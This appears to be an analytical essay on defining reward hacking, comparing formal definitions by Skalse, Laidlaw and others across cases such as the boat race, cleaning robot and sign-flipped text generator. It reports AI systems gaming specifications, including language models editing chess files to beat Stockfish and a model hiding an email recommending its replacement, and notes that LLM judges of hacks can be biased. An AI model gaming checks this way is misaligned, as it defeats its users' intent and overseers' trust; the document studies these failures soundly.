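In some entries, the system arguably achieved the intended outcome. In one, a robot arm had learned many ways to move a small box around a table. The experimenters then disabled its gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, evolution produced a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart and wedged the box between them, so the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

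The goal was to move the box to as many places as possible. If that is the true reward, it matches the proxy and the forced grip is an excellent solution. But the forced grip ruined the experiment if the experimenters wanted to know what an arm can do without grasping. Lehman and colleagues take the second view and write that the grip undermined the experimenters' intent. Yet they classify a similar result as legitimate. A team evolving gaits for a six-legged robot asked for one in which no foot touched the ground. They thought this was impossible, but the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows. Both systems got around a restriction that the researchers had expected to hold. The difference may be that the gait team was collecting ways for a damaged robot to keep moving, which include walking on its elbows.

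Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, won the Trillion Credit Squadron competition two years in a row with fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules. One approach was to spend the trillion credits on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships. The entry on Eurisko doesn't identify either Lenat or the organizers as the designer, so it's unclear whose intention defines the true reward. If it is Lenat's and he wanted to win, the proxy and the true reward agree and there was no hack. The organizers presumably wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and Eurisko did badly by that standard.

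The entry on the reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* leaves open whether the game's makers meant the key to come back. It describes an agent that exploited a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console, but adds that the key's return may be deliberate. If it is, the agent was playing well. If it isn't, whether the agent was gaming the specification depends on whether the true reward counts points gained through a fault, a problem common to simulator exploits. Examining the original game could settle whether the key was meant to return.

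Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate unwanted tricks from welcome surprises, and this problem applies directly to these cases. They attribute the difference between the flipped brick and AlphaGo's Move 37 to whether the specification was correct, since an agent's ingenuity is useful when it is and can lead to gaming when it isn't. But judging whether a specification is correct requires knowing what the designer wanted, so the explanation doesn't help when that is in doubt.

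### The circularity objection

A test of a definition may prove nothing if the tester writes the true reward after the incident. Suppose somebody dislikes a policy with proxy return J′ and finds another policy, with a lower proxy return J, more acceptable. Let the true reward be the proxy minus a penalty c for any run that contains the disliked behavior. Whenever c is greater than J′ − J, switching to the disliked policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. In the earlier boat example, circling earned 60 and finishing earned 10, so any penalty above 50 is enough. Move 37 would likewise count as reward hacking under a true reward that penalized wins involving moves no professional would play.

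One way to supply the true reward is to specify it before the system runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* does this for eight test environments. It defines gaming as a high-scoring action that the developers or users did not intend, then gives each environment a specific criterion. In the coding tasks, one of the tests requires a wrong answer, so a program that passes them all has gamed the specification. In another task, a model decides which emails its user should read, and one email recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The model could have an innocent reason to hide that email, so the researchers compare how often it does so with how often it hides the same advice about an assistant for the messaging service Slack. They count only the excess as gaming.

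Criteria like these rule out hindsight, although they still reflect the researchers' view of what users want. For old incidents, there is little evidence of the true reward from before the event. Popov and colleagues published their account of the grasping reward after the arm had flipped the brick, and OpenAI explained its assumptions about the boat after it had circled. Conventions did exist beforehand, such as the common understanding that the point of a race is to finish it.

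It also helps to require that the true reward be general, so that it applies sensibly to behavior nobody has seen yet, as "finish the race" does. "The score, minus 51 for circling in the lagoon" is too specific, because a boat that found a second lagoon could circle there without penalty.

Another reply is to use several judges, so that one person's dislikes are less likely to decide the verdict. The judges need to make different mistakes, though. Belenky and colleagues had three language models judge sessions from Terminal-Wrench based on the agents' actions alone. Terminal-Wrench is a collection of recorded sessions in which AI agents carry out command-line tasks, sometimes by exploiting the checks. The chance that a judge rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean session was 95 percent for GPT-5.4, 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

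These figures are high, but Belenky and colleagues also found a bias. When GPT-5.4 could read the agents' reasoning, it gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to sessions in which agents were told to hack but did not, compared with 0.05 for ordinary clean sessions. The judge was apparently reacting to talk of hacking, and a panel of similar models might well share that error.

### The chess dispute

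In a dispute that began in 2025, people agreed about what happened but disagreed sharply about intent. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some edited the game's files instead of just playing. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to do this kind of thing, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when prompted. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that only o1-preview succeeded, winning 6 percent of its games.

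Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* calls this cheating and reports a larger effect in a later test of OpenAI's o3. Palisade had predicted that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning would get around obstacles "even when humans would prefer they didn't". Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to call it cheating when a model solves its task with the moves available to it. According to Xataka On, he thought it more likely that nobody had properly instructed the models to stick to legal moves.

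Both sides have a reasonable case. A programmer who wants to see how a chess engine handles a lost position may routinely edit a game file, and a request to win does not by itself establish that the game is a contest of skill. On the other hand, chess has well-known rules, and a request to beat an opponent normally includes them. Some models kept to the rules without being told to, which suggests that the request could be read this way.

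In a formal decision problem, the proxy reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If the user wanted a win by any means, the true reward is the same as the proxy and there was no hack. If the user wanted a win by legal moves, editing the files has a true return of 0. But honest play against Stockfish also has a true return of about 0, because these models would almost always lose. Switching from honest play to editing therefore lowers the true return only by the chance of an honest win, which is small or zero. Editing is clearly a hack only if the true reward ranks an honest loss above a win by editing. Someone measuring chess skill would want that ranking, and most critics of the models probably have it in mind, but it isn't part of the score or the instruction to win.

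An explicit prohibition would remove most of the ambiguity about what the user wanted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that, in its environments, telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Unclear intent can't explain the gaming that remained. The gaming that stopped is harder to interpret, because those models may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or understood it but followed only what the user spelled out.

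## Testing whether two rewards rank behaviour differently

Once an entry has a proxy reward and a true reward, a simple formal test is to look for two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues based their definition of reward hacking on this test, then asked how often any proxy could pass it.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

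J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable. "Environment" here means everything in a Markov decision process except the reward. The claim that a game's score is hackable is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the environment and the policies, and the choice of policies matters a great deal.

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie never counts as a disagreement. A pair can still be unhackable if R₁ gives one policy a higher expected return than another and R₂ gives both the same return. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because the rewards are equivalent, meaning they put all the policies in the same order, or because one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

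The definition is symmetric, so it makes no difference which reward is the proxy. This is counterintuitive, since the proxy and the true reward have different roles. But requiring the proxy return to rise would not change which pairs of rewards meet the definition. If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then switching from one of those policies to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

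Unhackability is not transitive, however. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward, so if the relation were transitive, every pair of rewards would be unhackable. Checking a proxy against an intermediate reward, and that reward against the true one, therefore does not establish that the proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also define a one-way version, called simplification. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it never reverses a preference of R₁, keeps all of R₁'s ties, and adds at least one new tie. Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilization, a proposal to pick a policy at random from the best few percent instead of taking the single best one, which similarly treats those policies as equally good.

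### The cleaning robot

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's return is the sum for the rooms it cleans. It has eight policies, one for each set of rooms, including the empty set. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Verdict | Where the rewards disagree |
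|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In the top two rows, the designer leaves rooms out of the proxy. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, because any set of rooms with a higher proxy return contains at least as many rooms. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it gives 1 to cleaning the attic and 0 to cleaning the other two rooms, although the true values are 1 and 2.

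In the bottom two rows, the designer tells the robot that every room counts equally. This is harmless when the kitchen is worth 2, because any two rooms are then worth more than any one. When the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy ranks them the other way round. This reversal occurs whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

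The third pair is a simplification, since the proxy's only change is to rank equally some policies that the true reward ranks differently. The top pair is not a simplification, because the true reward ranks cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen equally, while the proxy ranks the attic higher. So leaving something out of a reward, which is the intuitive way to simplify it, can give a safe proxy that is not a simplification in the formal sense.

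Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely omit. Roughly, the omitted details together should not outweigh any of the included ones, but the designer has to compare sets of rooms to be sure an omission is safe. There are eight sets for three rooms and more than a million for 20.

### What happens when the robot can randomize

Both unhackable results in the table hold only if the robot never acts at random. For example, the true reward 1, 1, 1 and the proxy 1, 1, 0 passed the test. With these rewards, cleaning the attic and the kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. If the robot instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, its proxy return rises to 1.2 and its true return falls to 1.2, so allowing random behaviour makes the pair hackable.

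The reason is that expected return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the number of times, on average, that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the usual way. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the expected return:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a).

The reward function enters this formula only through R, and the policy only through F. Each policy is a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair, and each reward function is a direction in that space. A policy ranks higher if its point lies further along the reward's direction. If a robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected visit counts and return are halfway between those of the two policies, whatever the reward function.

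Skalse and colleagues use such mixtures to show that interesting unhackable pairs do not exist among all policies, including those with memory. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must then be best under both, because otherwise the two rewards would rank their respective best policies in opposite orders. For the same reason, some policy must be worst under both. If an agent plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its expected reward is a fraction λ of the way from worst to best under both rewards, and varying λ lets it reach any point in between.

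If another policy lay 30 percent of the way from worst to best under R₁ but 50 percent of the way under R₂, the mixture with λ = 0.4 would beat it under R₁ and lose to it under R₂, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Every policy must therefore lie at the same fraction under both rewards. This means that the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and that the returns under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the returns under the other.

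This argument applies only if the agent can remember its initial coin toss, which a stationary policy can't do because it depends only on the present state. In a hallway, choosing a direction once and sticking to it is different from choosing left or right afresh at each step. For stationary policies, the proof uses visit counts directly. Starting from any policy that gives every action some probability, small adjustments to those probabilities can shift the visit counts in every available direction. If the two rewards point in different directions within that space, some small adjustment increases one expected reward and decreases the other.

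The resulting theorem holds in every finite environment, whatever its transition probabilities. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy and all sufficiently small changes to it, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards is equivalent on the whole set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, proves the same theorem with a more general argument. The argument compares how the two returns change under small changes of policy and does not rely on linearity in the reward.

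Short summaries of the theorem often omit part of it. According to the original paper's abstract, two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". This omits equivalent pairs, such as a reward and the same reward doubled. Laidlaw and colleagues write that a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which omits trivial proxies. They also don't specify the set of policies, which the abstract gives as all stochastic policies.

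Krakovna and colleagues, in the DeepMind (2020) post on specification gaming, note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Potential-based shaping gives each state a fixed number and rewards the agent for the change in that number, adjusted for discounting. A boat would gain reward for moving forward along the track and lose as much for moving back, so circling would give it no net reward. Such a bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so a designer can add it to the true reward and get an equivalent proxy that is neither constant nor hackable.

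### Restricting the policies to good or predictable ones

The theorem still applies under two restrictions that Skalse and colleagues consider as ways to exclude policies no competent agent would learn. One keeps only near-optimal policies, whose return is within some small amount ε of the best possible. The other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is less than 1. The theorem applies because both sets still contain open sets.

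The illustrative numbers for the boat race show why the first restriction fails. A boat that circles 99 percent of the time and otherwise finishes scores 59.5, just below the maximum of 60. Switching to circling every time raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.01. The two rewards rank these policies differently, but hardly anyone would care about the difference. The theorem guarantees a disagreement somewhere in the set but puts no lower limit on its size.

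### Finite lists of policies

The situation is better for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward on such a set, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the reward into its opposite. With finitely many policies, a preference between two of them can't reverse without first becoming a tie. Stopping at the first new tie therefore gives a reward that ties some policies the original ranked differently, but doesn't reverse any preference.

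The original theorem needs a small correction. It requires only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough if all the visit counts lie on one line. In that case, gradually reversing the reward makes all the policies tie at the same moment, so the path passes through a trivial reward. This always happens with a set of just two policies, because two rewards either rank them the same way or in opposite orders, unless one reward is indifferent between them and therefore trivial.

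The correction is minor for the theory, but it affects the many entries on the master list that have only two policies to compare. In those entries, if the intended behavior scores higher under the true reward, the definition reduces to whether the unwanted behavior scores higher under the proxy.

Even with a finite set of policies, a designer can't choose freely which ones to treat as equal. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, one leading to each state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. Its four deterministic policies are to stay where it is, to switch at every step, to go to state 0 and remain there, and to go to state 1 and remain there. Of the 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, only 12 correspond to any reward function.

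The visit counts explain the missing 12. Working them out gives

J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch),

whatever the rewards are. The average return of the two "go to" policies is therefore a weighted average of the returns from staying and switching. No reward can put both "go to" policies above the other two, or both below, which excludes eight rankings. The unequal weights exclude another four.

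The same equation limits the possible ties. Suppose the designer's reward ranks the policies, from worst to best, as go to 0, stay, go to 1, switch. A simplification can make the two lowest policies equal, for example by giving them a return of 1 each, with 3 for going to 1 and 5 for switching. But making the middle two equal without reversing any preference forces all four returns to be the same. Skalse and colleagues released software that finds the possible rankings and simplifications for a given environment and set of policies. In principle, someone could write an entry from the master list as a small decision problem and run the software on it.

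### The verdict on the boat race

The three named policies in the boat race allow three comparisons.

| Change of policy | Proxy return | True return | Do the rewards disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From idling to finishing | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | No |
| From idling to circling | 0 to 60 | 0 to 0 | No, the true reward is tied |
| From finishing to circling | 10 to 60 | 1 to 0 | Yes |

One disagreement is enough to make the score hackable with respect to finishing. If we remove circling from the set, only the top row remains and the two rewards agree, so the pair is unhackable even though neither reward has changed. The pair stays unhackable if the boat can also choose at random between idling and finishing. If it finishes with probability p, its returns are 10p and p, which rise together.

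On the short list, the score is hackable because the lagoon makes circling possible. With all policies in the set, it would be hackable even without the lagoon. A boat could hit nine of the ten targets and stop before the finish line, which scores 9 and has a true return of 0. Another could steer around every target and finish, for a score of 0 and a true return of 1. Changing from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the true return.

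This verdict has some basis, because the score gives no reward for crossing the line. But the test gives the same verdict for a course where training would probably have gone well as for the course where it went badly. When the set contains every policy, almost any entry on the master list will count as hackable once someone writes down a true reward that ranks policies differently from the proxy, so the result is very little evidence about the incident. Testing a short list of policies is more informative, provided that the tester reports which policies are on it.

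Passing the test on a short list can also mean very little. Suppose the proxy gives the boat one point for leaving the starting area. Finishing and circling both earn the point, and idling earns nothing. This proxy is unhackable with respect to finishing on the three-policy list, since it never scores a worse policy above a better one. But the boat earns nothing extra by finishing, so an agent that circled for ever would get the highest possible proxy return.

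The set of policies can also come from training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code. The proxy is the chance that the checker accepts an answer, and the true return is the chance that the answer is correct. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and look for disagreement between the proxy and the true return only among the policies that the model passes through during training.

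In their analysis, a disagreement appears when acceptance rises but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises enough to lower the chance of a correct answer. Suppose that acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 percent. The chance of a correct answer then falls from 45 to 42 percent, so the earlier and later policies are a disagreeing pair. If the share of wrong answers rose only to 20 percent, the chance of a correct answer would rise to 48 percent, and they would not be a disagreeing pair. Restricting the set in this way brings the definition much closer to a recorded event, but it requires a record of the policies during training, which entries on the master list don't have.

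### Proxies that omit something the designer wants

The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen, partly because cleaning one room took nothing away from another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when the things a person wants compete for limited resources. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. A robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy, within the limits of what is feasible.

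One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

To illustrate the effect with invented values, suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, all four attributes reach 5 at the same point. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero.

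| State | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 16 |
| All four equal | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy helps at first and then does harm, and the final state is worse than the starting one. The two rewards also rank the two later states in opposite orders, which is the kind of disagreement that makes a pair hackable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same rise and fall in their own version of the example, and find that the system eventually loses utility whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

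They prove two general results. The first is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot can always trade a little more of it for something the proxy rewards. This need not be disastrous if the lowest value is tolerable. The second, stronger result gives conditions under which it is disastrous. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level. With some technical assumptions, the condition on large changes holds if each attribute has diminishing benefits and rising costs.

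This conclusion, that optimization will do harm, is much stronger than hackability, which only makes harm possible. It also needs much stronger assumptions. Skalse and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to arbitrary finite environments, without assuming diminishing benefits or rising costs. The boat race doesn't fit the model of omitted attributes very well. The proxy did leave out finishing, but the boat went into the lagoon because it was rewarded for hitting targets, which the designers did not want for its own sake.

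*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is closer to that case. In its example, reaching the final goal earns an agent a large reward M but commits it to a long wait in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. An agent that stays on the stepping stone collects M/20 at every step, which is more than the average reward from pursuing the goal if the wait is long enough. A small reward for a means can therefore be as harmful as omitting something important.

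One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. A suitable proxy then matches the true utility exactly in every state the robot can still reach. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, this restricts the set of policies, like removing circling from the boat's list. The remedy is hard to apply because the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

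Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first revision. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can steadily improve the outcome by always choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them.

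### The objection that the definition is too strict

If nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, the label may be of little use. Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive", and the cleaning robot example supports their view. The true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. This pair is hackable, but a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The difference in how the two rewards rank policies matters only if something stops the robot from cleaning every room.

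A less demanding standard looks only at the best policy under the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if that policy's true return is below the highest achievable. By this standard, the boat's score is misspecified on the three-policy list, but the equal-value proxy for the cleaning robot is not.

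Skalse and colleagues anticipated the alternative of considering only the best policy. Agents often fail to find that policy, and better training can suddenly produce new behavior. Their paper cites HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel after researchers tuned its training more carefully, and scored so highly that it broke the simulator. A standard based only on the best policy would miss exploits that an agent finds before reaching it. The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick had probably found such an exploit, since a finished stack would have earned more reward.

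The strict definition makes no assumption about the path training takes, so an unhackable proxy would be safe with any learning algorithm, however erratic. It was reasonable to check first whether such a guarantee was possible. For large sets of policies it isn't, except in uninteresting cases. This negative result is useful because it shows that anyone who wants safety from an imperfect proxy has to restrict the policies, limit the optimization or accept a weaker guarantee.

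They also acknowledge that, because the definition is symmetric, a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy even if no agent would ever come across it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind are a greater concern, because an agent might learn one early and lose it later as training raises the proxy return further. They suggest weighting disagreements between the two rewards by how likely training is to encounter them. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later online summary of the paper, calls the paper's notion of unhackability fairly strong and suggests that weaker versions may be enough in practice.

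One weaker version ignores small disagreements. Skalse and colleagues propose counting a pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for faulty models of the environment, but requires the gap to exceed ε on both sides. For the boat, a threshold of 0.05 on the true return would ignore the 0.01 lost by a nearly perfect circler and count the full point lost by switching from finishing to circling. It would still flag the course without a lagoon, where stopping short of the line also loses a full point. The threshold also depends on the units of the true reward, which the tester has had to invent for most entries.

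These concessions weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized, because a disagreement over how to rank policies may be tiny or may involve a policy that training never reaches. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that inference. They recommend training a policy on the learned reward in a controlled setting and checking how it behaves before using it.

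## Testing against a reference policy

The ranking test compares every pair of policies in a set, including policies that no agent would learn. Laidlaw and colleagues instead pick one policy to represent ordinary behavior in the environment, and judge both the proxy and the trained agent against it. In traffic, this reference policy could be the way people normally drive. For a chatbot, it could be the language model before reinforcement learning.

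### What the definition requires

Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition of reward hacking to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never sensible stand-ins for the true reward, and to set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. Without such a level, a language model that gives mediocre answers after training might count as a reward hacker just because better answers were possible.

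Their test for a reasonable proxy comes from how designers work. They argue that designers usually picture a range of behavior and write a reward that suits it. In their traffic simulator, the true reward favors short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of the cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a sensible thing to reward. Formally, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward:

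r = E_ref[ (R_proxy − J_proxy(π_ref)) / σ_proxy · (R_true − J_true(π_ref)) / σ_true ] > 0.

E_ref is an average over states and actions, weighted by how often the reference policy π_ref visits them. J is the expected return, rescaled to an average reward per step, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward over the same visits. The formula gives no weight to states and actions that π_ref never reaches, so the two rewards can differ there by any amount.

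The level of true reward is whatever the reference policy earns. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for a correlated proxy does worse than that:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

The proxy itself is hackable if a policy that maximizes proxy return falls below this level. In the traffic simulator, a self-driving car learns to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it. Cars on the highway no longer have to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rises, but the cars on the ramp never reach their destinations.

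This definition is much less strict than the ranking test. When the kitchen is worth 3, the cleaning robot's equal-value proxy is hackable under the ranking test but safe under this definition, because no reference policy can do better than cleaning all three rooms.

### A guarantee for policies that stay close

The correlation also gives a lower bound on how well an optimized policy does:

(J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

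The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. On the right is the improvement in proxy reward, minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, and as the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies' visit counts increases. Writing μ for each policy's share of visits to a state and action,

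χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

The proof divides the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part that doesn't. Under the reference policy, the leftover part averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can exploit the leftover part only by shifting visits toward places where that part is high. The penalty equals the most a policy can gain from a shift of a given size.

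Suppose cars block the ramp 1 percent of the time under the reference policy and 50 percent of the time under the new one, and nothing else changes. The divergence is then about 24, because the formula divides by the small original share. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is about three standard deviations, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than that. If the cars never blocked the ramp under the reference policy, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

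A positive value of the bound therefore shows that a policy is not hacking, but a negative value is inconclusive. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which some policy improves on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. An agent trained to maximize the bound can always fall back on the reference policy, so it avoids hacking but may not improve.

Developers already penalize chatbots for moving away from an earlier model, but they compare action probabilities, usually with a different measure called KL divergence. When a chatbot gives a single response to a prompt, comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing visit counts. Over many steps, the two comparisons can give very different results. In a simulator of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy but takes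 the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this method by training an agent against the worst true reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their bound is also tighter. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1.44 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the original bound guarantees a true gain of 0.35 standard deviations and theirs guarantees 0.40. They report better worst-case returns than the original method achieves. They also point out that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in states the reference policy never visits. Many recorded exploits take place in such states.

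### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on a language model, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and three simulators from earlier research on reward hacking, which model traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose. For the simulators, they trained reference policies to imitate existing methods: a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller, and a mix of hand-written and real government lockdown strategies. The language model's reference policy was an earlier version trained on examples of good responses. For the gridworld, they trained a reference policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10 percent of the time, to leave room for improvement.

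They first confirmed that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy in each of the five environments. They then trained some agents on the proxy alone and others on the proxy with various penalties for moving away from the reference policy. They ran the training five times for every type and strength of penalty. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. The column for penalized training shows the best result from any type and strength of penalty.

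| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, so all five count as reward hacking. In the traffic environment, the true reward was about 25 times as negative as under the reference policy. With the best penalty, agents beat the reference policy in every environment, though only slightly for the language model.

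This is good evidence that the definition covers typical cases of reward hacking. It is weaker evidence that the definition excludes the right cases, because all five environments were meant to show hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings mainly so that agents would optimize the proxy well and hacking would occur when there was no penalty. That makes sense for testing a remedy, but an environment with a flawed proxy and a harmless result would also have been useful.

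The results with penalties also depend on the penalty's strength. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best one by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. In traffic, with a chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions, a strength of 0.00001 gave a median true reward of −54.35 thousand, nearly as bad as no penalty. Doubling the strength gave −1.35 thousand, but with a standard deviation of about 30 thousand, so at least one of the five runs probably went badly wrong. Doubling it again gave the −1.15 thousand in the table, with very little variation. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with the unknown true reward.

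The language model's "true" reward is also a stand-in, from a larger model trained to predict people's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that agents could hack it too with enough optimization.

### The text generator with a flipped sign

The master list's "Text generator" entry comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues. They showed people a book excerpt with four continuations and asked them to choose the most positive and happy one. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from its original way of writing. They told the labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

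While changing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally produce incoherent text, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained toward the lowest-rated content. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that labelers should be able to stop a training run, much as workers can pull a cord to stop a Toyota assembly line.

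The natural reference policy is the original language model. If the intended reward is treated as the true reward, the proxy is its negative, so the two have a correlation of −1 under any reference policy whose outputs vary in quality. The penalty doesn't change this, because it is zero when the model behaves exactly like the original. If human judgment is treated as the true reward instead, the correlation is weaker but still negative, provided that the reward model had learned anything useful. The definition therefore excludes the entry, even though the true reward fell far below the original model's level.

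There is a good case for this exclusion, because Ziegler and colleagues chose a reasonable reward but the program optimized something else. Researchers can learn a lot from the incident about checking code and watching training runs, but little about how to choose a proxy.

However, the exclusion leads to an odd result when a bug reverses only part of a reward. Suppose the true reward is the sum of two unrelated scores, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. If a bug reverses the score that varies less, the faulty reward has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward and is an acceptable proxy. If it reverses the score that varies more, the correlation is −0.6 and the faulty reward isn't a proxy. The same programming mistake can therefore count as reward hacking when it is minor but not when it is severe. A record of harmful failures should still include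 the text generator, whether or not it meets this definition.

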